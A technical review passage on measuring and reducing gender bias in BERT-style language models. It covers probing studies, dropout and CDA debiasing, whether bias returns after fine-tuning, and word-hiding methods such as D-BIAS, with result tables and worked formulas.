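Klein and colleagues tested whether the gender information in a model's vectors for occupations comes from the occupation or from the rest of the sentence. They probed these vectors in Dutch sentences that state the person's gender. The probe recovered the stated gender in 82.55 per cent of sentences where that gender fitted the stereotype for the job, but in only 43.71 per cent where it did not, which is worse than chance. Much of the gender information must therefore have come from the occupation.

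This test could be run before and after dropout. If dropout weakened the stereotype, accuracy should rise on the sentences that contradict it. If dropout only damaged the model's ability to use gender information, accuracy on both kinds of sentence should move towards 50 per cent.

### Stereotypes that survive debiasing

Another way to isolate stereotypes is to probe words whose definitions don't specify a gender. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, did this with word embeddings after each of two debiasing methods. The first, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes the vectors of neutral words and removes the direction that separates "he" from "she". The second, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then discard.

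Gonen and Goldberg excluded words such as "mother" and "queen", then selected the 5,000 remaining words that had the strongest gender associations before debiasing. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. It predicted a word's original association correctly 88.88 per cent of the time after the first method, compared with 98.25 per cent before debiasing. For GN-GloVe the figure was 96.53 per cent, compared with 98.65 per cent for ordinary embeddings.

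Gonen and Goldberg also sorted the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original associations with 92.5 per cent accuracy after the first debiasing method and 85.6 per cent after the second. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lay near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Debiasing had moved these words relative to the gendered ones but left them close to each other. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

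This kind of failure is easy to understand because both methods target the same gender direction that their inventors used to measure success. The result shows that a large fall in one bias score can leave most of the stereotype in place, but not that dropout hides bias in the same way, since dropout doesn't target that direction.

Tokpo and colleagues applied the idea to BERT Large and ALBERT Large. They trained a linear probe on the vectors of words that are gendered by definition, such as "she" and "man", then tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". They used only sentences with no gendered words from their list, so the probe could not rely on a nearby pronoun. An accuracy of 50 per cent would mean the probe could not detect the stereotype. They measured the probe's confidence as the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5.

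| Treatment | BERT accuracy | BERT confidence | ALBERT accuracy | ALBERT confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 0.20 | 83% | 0.33 |
| CDA | 75% | 0.16 | 63% | 0.12 |
| Context-debias | 62% | 0.16 | 63% | 0.19 |
| SentenceDebias | 76% | 0.02 | 82% | 0.02 |

Context-debias retrains a model so that the vectors for stereotyped words are at right angles to those for gendered words. It reduced the probe's accuracy the most in BERT. SentenceDebias almost eliminated the probe's confidence, but the probe still picked the stereotyped gender nearly as often as before. A later classifier could amplify this faint signal.

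Probe accuracies in the low sixties may mean that little of the stereotype was left in the model. The male stereotype list has 30 different words and the female list has 21, so a probe that always predicted "male" might be right about 60 per cent of the time.

The CDA version of BERT in this experiment is Google's 2020 model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar apparently tested the same model and found that its compression was about half that of the released BERT. But the probe for stereotyped words lost only three points of accuracy. The large fall in compression is therefore weak evidence that the stereotypes had gone, and a fall after dropout would be just as hard to interpret.

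Tokpo and colleagues did not probe Google's dropout models, but anyone could run the same test on them without further training. That would test dropout better than probing whole biographies, which contain legitimate clues to gender.

### When debiasing makes bias easier to read

Debiasing can also increase how much information about a bias can be read from a model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. To discourage this, engineers train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then give the main model less credit for examples the weak one already gets right.

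These methods raised the models' accuracy on sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut, from 38.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to between 53.2 and 75.3 per cent. But they also made overlapping words easier for a probe to detect. Compression was 1.9 in the pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one of the methods, compression rose further.

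Greater robustness went with greater compression in six of seven comparisons, but on another data set two of the methods improved the answers without raising compression. Mendelson and Belinkov add that more readable information is not necessarily bad. A model may have to recognise that two sentences share all their words before it can stop treating this as proof.

The parallel with dropout is loose, because the experiment dealt with shortcuts in particular data sets rather than social stereotypes, and its methods gave the main model direct information about which examples to treat as unreliable. Still, it clearly shows that bias in a model's answers and information about that bias inside the model can move in opposite directions.

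### Whether leftover information matters

Gender information in a model is harmless if nothing uses it. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested how easily it could come back into use. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original examples or one of three altered sets. The altered sets were made by subsampling, which drops examples until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women; oversampling, which repeats examples to reach the same balance; and scrubbing, which deletes first names and gendered words.

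They then froze each model, discarded its output layer and trained a new one on the original examples. The table shows the correlation between the gap in true positive rates and the share of women in each occupation, before and after this replacement.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Correlation before | Correlation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
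| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appeared to cut the correlation by more than half, but nearly all of it returned with the new output layer. Compression was only slightly lower than in the model trained on the original data, which was an early sign of this. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial and recommend using compression to detect it before anyone reuses a model.

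How well compression predicts bias depends on the task. For coreference, compression accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. For the occupation correlations in the table, it accounted for only 5 per cent before the replacement and 30 per cent after. The scrubbed model had less than half the compression of the subsampled one, but the two ended up with almost the same correlation.

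A further experiment shows that readable information need not affect decisions. Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's pretrained parameters unchanged and trained only an output layer on the subsampled biographies. The vectors contained as much gender information as before, but the output layer had learned not to rely on it, and the correlation was just 0.15.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also tested how fine-tuning changes the vectors. When they trained untreated versions of BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa Base to predict occupations, compression fell sharply, often below that of random networks given the same training. They suggest that much of the bias in models fine-tuned this way may come from the new output layer. If so, gender information that dropout leaves in a pretrained model might matter less after fine-tuning than in a search system that uses the vectors unchanged. They did not repeat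 the experiment with the dropout models.

Information inside a model can point to a different gender than its answers do. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. When a picture left a worker's gender unclear, the models' internal vectors for a florist, nurse or preschool teacher leaned female, but some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. Anyone who judged these models only by their answers would get the direction of the internal association wrong. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) found that more feminine vectors for first names often go with higher probabilities for female-dominated jobs, but that detecting bias reliably from such vectors remains difficult.

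### Erasing gender to see whether the model uses it

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and watching what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this method for language models. In the simplest case, a linear probe finds a direction w, scaled to length 1, along which the vectors for two groups differ. The researcher then subtracts from each vector h the part that lies along w:

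$$\tilde{h} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w · h is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is zero, so that probe can no longer separate the groups. The rest of the model then runs on the new vector. If its predictions change, it was using the information.

Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so the method needs controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full logic in four steps:

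1. Check that the model contains the information.
2. Remove it and measure the effect on predictions.
3. Remove the same amount of random information from another copy and check that the effect is smaller.
4. Put the information back and check that performance recovers.

The original experiments erased information with INLP, the repeated-classifier method that Meade and colleagues also tested as a way to reduce bias. The 2025 paper argues for two newer techniques that should remove the target information more precisely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the whole approach assumes that a probe can read the property and that the erasure works. The second assumption may be harder to meet after dropout, because a network that has spread gender information across more units could still have a usable amount of it after one direction is removed.

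Nobody appears to have published an erasure experiment on a language model trained with elevated dropout. The released BERT Large and its higher-dropout version from 2020 would be natural models to compare. A researcher could erase gender from the vector for "nurse" in a middle layer of each model, then measure how the probabilities of "he" and "she" change in "The nurse said that ___ was tired". The erasure has to be at the occupation word, because erasing gender at the gap would prevent the model from choosing between the pronouns.

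Suppose a probe can still detect "female" in the representation of "nurse" in both the original BERT and the dropout version. If erasing that gender information shifts the pronoun probabilities only in the original, dropout has left the stereotype in the model but stopped it from affecting this prediction. If the probabilities shift in both, the dropout version still uses the stereotype, and comparing the sizes of the shifts would show how much dropout had weakened its effect.

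## What happens after fine-tuning for a task

Developers usually fine-tune a BERT-style model before putting it to use, so a lower bias score in the pretrained model matters little if the difference disappears during that training. Part of the improvement from elevated dropout remained after fine-tuning on the sentence-similarity task STS-B, but none was visible in occupation classification, which is closer to a real decision about a person.

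### STS-B: part of the improvement lasts

Webster and colleagues tracked the released, dropout and CDA versions of BERT Large during fine-tuning on STS-B. They first froze each network and used it only as a source of vectors, then let training change every layer. Where gendered correlations appeared, they grew along with accuracy on the task. Correlations in the dropout and CDA models stayed below those in the released model, with the dropout model ending at 0.43 and the released model at 0.56. They concluded that fine-tuning reintroduces gendered correlations, but that models treated with dropout or CDA resist relearning them.

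The low correlations at the start do not mean that the stereotype was absent. A model that cannot yet do the task gives almost arbitrary ratings, which have no link to employment figures. The difference at the end is better evidence, because by then every layer could have changed. But the dropout model was also less accurate, and its scores varied widely between runs. A run that failed to learn the task might have a low correlation for that reason alone. Comparing the models at equal accuracy would remove this doubt.

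Most of the associations behind the returning correlations probably came from pretraining, and fine-tuning gave BERT a task in which they could show. STS-B has only about 5,700 training examples, and *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) reports 1,304 feminine and 2,126 masculine words in them. That is very little text from which to learn which of 60 occupations employ more women. If the associations did come from pretraining, the dropout model still held part of the stereotype before fine-tuning began.

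Webster and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with part of the network frozen, from the embedding layer alone up to 23 of the 24 layers. With 16 layers frozen, they found that the dropout model's correlation was lower and its accuracy was still strong. Freezing more layers lowered the correlation further, but accuracy gradually declined too. They suggest partial freezing as an additional way to reduce correlations.

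The further fall may have occurred because the model, with fewer trainable layers, relearned less of the stereotype, or because it became too weak at the task to express it. The first explanation is more plausible at 16 layers, where accuracy held up. Beyond that point, the experiment does not show which is right. The CDA model matched the released model's accuracy however many layers were frozen, and its correlations were lower than the dropout model's. It was therefore the better choice for a developer who wanted to freeze most of the network. The team left out ALBERT because its layers share parameters, so some cannot be frozen while others are trained.

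### Why Bias in Bios did not change

On Bias in Bios, dropout did not change how closely the gap between men's and women's true positive rates follows the share of women in an occupation. One of two possible explanations Webster and colleagues give is label noise, since a program assigned the occupation labels and some of them are wrong.

Label noise that affects men and women equally is not enough to explain the result. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels are wrong for both, and the classifier never reproduces a wrong label. Each measured true positive rate is then 90 per cent of the real one, and each measured gap between men and women is 90 per cent of the real gap. If dropout had halved the real slope, the measured slope would also have halved, from 0.29 to about 0.15. That change would have been visible, because it is much larger than the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03.

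If the labels are wrong more often for one gender, those errors could hide an improvement. Suppose that 15 per cent of the women labelled as surgeons are not surgeons, compared with 5 per cent of the men, and that a classifier recognises 90 per cent of real surgeons of either gender. Its measured rates would be 0.85 × 90, or 76.5 per cent, for women and 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 per cent, for men. No change to the model could remove that nine-point gap. Webster and colleagues do not report whether the label errors differ by gender.

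Their other explanation is that a classifier doesn't have to ignore gender to perform equally well for men and women, and may even need to use it. Imagine that biographies of male surgeons tend to name operations, while those of female surgeons tend to mention patient care. A classifier that ignored gender might mistake many of the women for physicians, while one that used it could learn that a woman whose biography mentions patient care may still be a surgeon.

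This explains why the other scores can fall without the gap shrinking. The unchanged gap can still do harm, because a recruiter using the classifier would miss as many female surgeons as before.

A third explanation is that the model relearns the bias during fine-tuning. Bias in Bios supplies about 250,000 training examples, over 40 times as many as STS-B, and Webster and colleagues left the pronouns in, so fine-tuning can connect "she" with particular occupations directly, whatever dropout did beforehand. Dropout's effects on BERT fit this explanation. The correlation fell by 73 per cent in the coreference test, where the pretrained network stayed frozen, and by 23 per cent on STS-B, where fine-tuning on a small data set could change every layer. There was no improvement on Bias in Bios, where fine-tuning could also change every layer and the data set was much larger. The results for CDA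 fit less well, because the correlation fell by more on STS-B (89 per cent) than on coreference (32 per cent), but CDA did not improve the Bias in Bios slope either.

### A test on 28 models

Kaneko and colleagues took seven released models (four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and ALBERT Base) and made three debiased copies of each. They made one by continuing pretraining on news commentary with hidden dropout at 0.20 and attention dropout at 0.15, another with CDA, and the third with a version of Context-debias.

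They scored all 28 models with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, a variant that leaves the whole sentence visible while the model scores its words. They then fine-tuned the models for three tasks: Bias in Bios, the STS-B gender test, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the third task, "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral". The bias score is the difference in how often the model gives that answer for women and for men.

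All three methods, including dropout, generally lowered the pretrained models' bias scores. After fine-tuning, bias was lower than in the untreated models on STS-B but higher on Bias in Bios and the inference task. In 2020, dropout had also reduced bias on STS-B but not on occupation classification, and these results extend that pattern to more models.

Kaneko and colleagues attribute the difference to biases that models can learn from the task data. The sentences may contain stereotypes, or the labels may add them. For example, a label may wrongly mark "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking", even though neither sentence is stereotyped by itself. The researchers also found more masculine than feminine words in all three data sets. The imbalance was smallest in STS-B and largest in the inference data, and the number of models that became more biased followed the same order.

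However, ordering the data sets by size gives the same order, from 5,700 examples in STS-B to 251,000 in Bias in Bios and 393,000 in the inference task. More training gives the model more opportunity to change, so size could explain the pattern just as well as word counts do. Kaneko and colleagues mention this possibility. Also, an excess of masculine words doesn't connect men with any particular job, so it isn't a stereotype.

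BERT Base and RoBERTa Large were saved every 500 steps of fine-tuning, up to step 5,500, to track how their bias changed. Bias rose on every task in both the original and the debiased versions, and the debiased versions' advantage shrank as training continued. In some cases a debiased version was more biased than the original even early on. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because a classifier that has not yet learned to recognise surgeons misses male and female surgeons alike, so it shows little bias at first. The shrinking advantage is therefore the stronger evidence that fine-tuning undoes debiasing.

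### Whether pretrained scores predict decisions

With 28 models, Kaneko and colleagues could also check whether a good intrinsic score goes with a good extrinsic one. They used Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of models and asks whether the two measures rank them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked alike} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For n = 28 there are 378 pairs. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as unrelated rankings would on average. The table gives τ for the models before and after fine-tuning on the task data. An asterisk marks a value that differs significantly from zero.

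| Task measure | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias in Bios | −0.02 → 0.24 | −0.17 → −0.17 | −0.20 → 0.11 |
| STS-B | 0.53* → 0.38* | −0.08 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.30* → 0.17 |

The highest value, 0.53, means that StereoSet and the STS-B test agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs. StereoSet agreed with Bias in Bios on 49 per cent of pairs before fine-tuning, no better than chance. CrowS-Pairs did not significantly predict any of the task measures. Kaneko and colleagues advise against using intrinsic scores alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

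These correlations are not quite enough to answer the question about dropout. The 28 models are seven groups of four closely related models, so they provide less independent evidence than 28 unrelated models would. The correlations also mix differences between models with the effects of treatment. For example, RoBERTa Large might score worse than ALBERT on one measure and better on another even if dropout moved both measures in the same direction in every model. A more direct test would be to check whether the models whose StereoSet scores fell most after dropout also improved most on the task.

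Other comparisons mostly give similar results. According to Kaneko and colleagues, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found weak or negative correlations between association scores in static word embeddings and bias in coreference and hate-speech detection. Cao and colleagues found weak correlations for newer models and attributed them partly to measures that cover different groups or different ideas of bias. In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) observe that many debiasing methods score well on SEAT without similar gains on other tests.

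Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that we should not expect a connection between how a model represents a group and how well it works for that group's members. In their thought experiment, people from the north, east, west and south write reviews with the same small vocabulary. Northerners use "eastern" as a negative word, easterners use "western", westerners use "southern" and southerners use "northern". A sentiment classifier trained on these reviews associates all four words with negative opinions.

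If an engineer removes the association for "northern", the classifier gets worse for southerners, who used the word that way, and no better for northerners, who never did. Removing an association helps the group it concerns only if that group's members use the word more often than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues found little support in social science for the assumption that they do. They also compared three association measures with performance gaps in widely used language models and found no correlation.

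Their argument is about the people who write a text, while Bias in Bios is about the people a text describes. An association between "surgeon" and "he" could plausibly affect how a classifier labels a woman's biography, whoever wrote it. The thought experiment therefore does not rule out that dropout could help in occupation classification, but it means that an application's fairness must be tested separately.

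### How much bias comes back

Research conflicts on whether the effects of other debiasing methods last. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2020) fine-tuned a model on one task with an explicit objective to reduce bias, then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it on another task without that objective. They tested this on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference, and concluded that the approach works. Kaneko and colleagues object that the evidence on gender stereotypes came from one language model and two data sets. Jin and colleagues' training objective also specified which bias to reduce, which dropout does not do.

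Steed and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, according to *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with their paper. Biased associations in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final models' bias, and differences between the pretrained models had little effect. Pretraining still mattered, however, because deleting group terms from the fine-tuning data helped only when the model had not been pretrained.

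In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute by varying the task data. They debiased BERT Base with CDA, then fine-tuned it on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples with different shares of sentences containing female words. Small sets left the StereoSet score close to its level after CDA, and larger ones raised it, usually to no more than about 55. They propose that the debiased model's score is an approximate lower limit for the fine-tuned model's score, as long as the task data contains bias.

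The table shows BERT Base's results on three tasks. Lower task bias scores are better. After CDA and before fine-tuning, the model's StereoSet score was 53.20.

| Task | Accuracy without CDA | Accuracy with CDA | Task bias without CDA | Task bias with CDA | StereoSet after CDA and fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 0.795 | 0.751 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 54.94 |
| STS-B | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.197 | 0.184 | 54.53 |
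| Bias in Bios | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 54.78 |

The StereoSet score rose by less than two points. If the released model started at about 60, as it did in Meade and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning undid no more than about a quarter of the improvement. But the benefit in the tasks was small except on Bias in Bios, and accuracy fell by three to five points. So most of an intrinsic improvement can remain after fine-tuning and still make little difference to the model's decisions.

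Liu, Afshari and colleagues suspected that bias returns because fine-tuning overwrites the parameters that debiasing had changed. To test this, they estimated how much each attention head contributed to stereotyped pronoun choices before and after CDA, and picked out the heads that CDA had improved. They then fine-tuned with an added penalty for moving those heads away from their debiased values:

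$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \gamma \sum_{h} a_h \left\lVert \theta_h - \theta_h^{\text{CDA}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of head h, a is a weight based on how much the head matters for the task, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The bias score on Bias in Bios fell from 0.013 to 0.003, and accuracy fell by less than a point. The other two bias scores also improved. These results support the idea that overwriting causes at least part of the return of bias.

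No similar experiment with dropout appears to exist. If the lower limit applies here too, dropout has to reduce the pretrained model's bias before fine-tuning can preserve any reduction. In the tests by Meade and colleagues, dropout left BERT Base's StereoSet score for gender at about 60.

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) go further in *Robust Debias*, claiming that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias, but their evidence is weaker than the claim. They fine-tuned models to predict hidden words in template sentences about demographic groups, not to make decisions, and did not report the models' scores beforehand. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT's StereoSet score was 59.15 on one set of sentences, 61.49 on another and 63.93 on a third. The first score is about what other researchers report for the released model, so any amplification depended on the data. Their own method, which focuses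 training on the groups of sentences a model predicts worst, lowered the scores to between 52 and 57.

### Dropout on the task data

If much of the bias comes from fine-tuning, one option is to raise dropout at that stage. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) tried this and found a small average drop in performance, but did not measure whether the higher dropout reduced bias.

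The 2021 workshop paper *Debiasing Pre-Trained Sentence Encoders With WordDropouts on Fine-Tuning Data* proposes a more targeted approach, which removes words instead of internal values to weaken the influence of words highly correlated with group terms. According to its abstract, the method reduced bias more than a leading alternative on two of three tasks while accuracy stayed high.

Panda and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BIAS, and tested it in more detail. Deleting "she" from a biography leaves words such as "husband", from which a pretrained model can infer the same thing. D-BIAS finds these stand-ins, or proxies, by measuring how often each word w appears together with a group term a:

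$$\text{nPMI}(w, a) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\ln p(w,a)}$$

The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 biographies, 400 contain "she", 50 contain "husband" and 45 contain both. If the words occurred independently, we would expect 20 biographies to contain both. The numerator is ln(0.045/0.02), or 0.81, and the denominator is −ln(0.045), or 3.10, so the score is 0.26. D-BIAS replaces the group terms and every word that scores above a chosen threshold with BERT's token for a hidden word. It then fine-tunes the model on the altered text.

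Despite the name, D-BIAS has little in common with the dropout that Webster and colleagues used. It hides words instead of internal values, and it chooses them once, from the task data, instead of at random at every step. It also needs a list of group terms, so it lacks ordinary dropout's main advantage over CDA.

For comparison, Panda and colleagues also hid 30 per cent of words at random. The table gives their results on Bias in Bios, averaged over five runs. The gap is the root mean square of the gaps in true positive rates for each occupation.

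| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Gap, percentage points | Correlation of gap with share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 86.0% | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| Pronouns hidden | 85.9% | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| Random words hidden | 85.4% | 11.0 | 0.74 |
| Pronouns and proxies hidden (D-BIAS) | 84.4% | 8.8 | 0.73 |

D-BIAS reduced the gap by 39 per cent and accuracy by 1.6 points. Hiding random words reduced the gap by 24 per cent, which is more encouraging for untargeted methods than the unchanged slope in 2020. It is unclear whether the baseline included pronouns, though. Panda and colleagues write that they used biographies with names and pronouns already removed, in which case hiding pronouns should have made almost no difference. If the baseline did contain pronouns, the random version may not have, and their absence could explain part of its 24 per cent reduction.

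Random hiding did not help with the second task, which was to identify toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appears in 0.5 per cent of the training comments but in 3 per cent of the toxic ones, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a classifier that marked nearly every test sentence containing it as toxic. On test sentences built from templates, this classifier marked an average of 7.3 per cent of harmless sentences as toxic across about 50 group terms. The rate fell to 1.8 per cent with D-BIAS but was 7.7 per cent with random hiding. On real comments, D-BIAS lowered the rate from 3.6 to 1.7 per cent, while random hiding raised it to 4.9 per cent.
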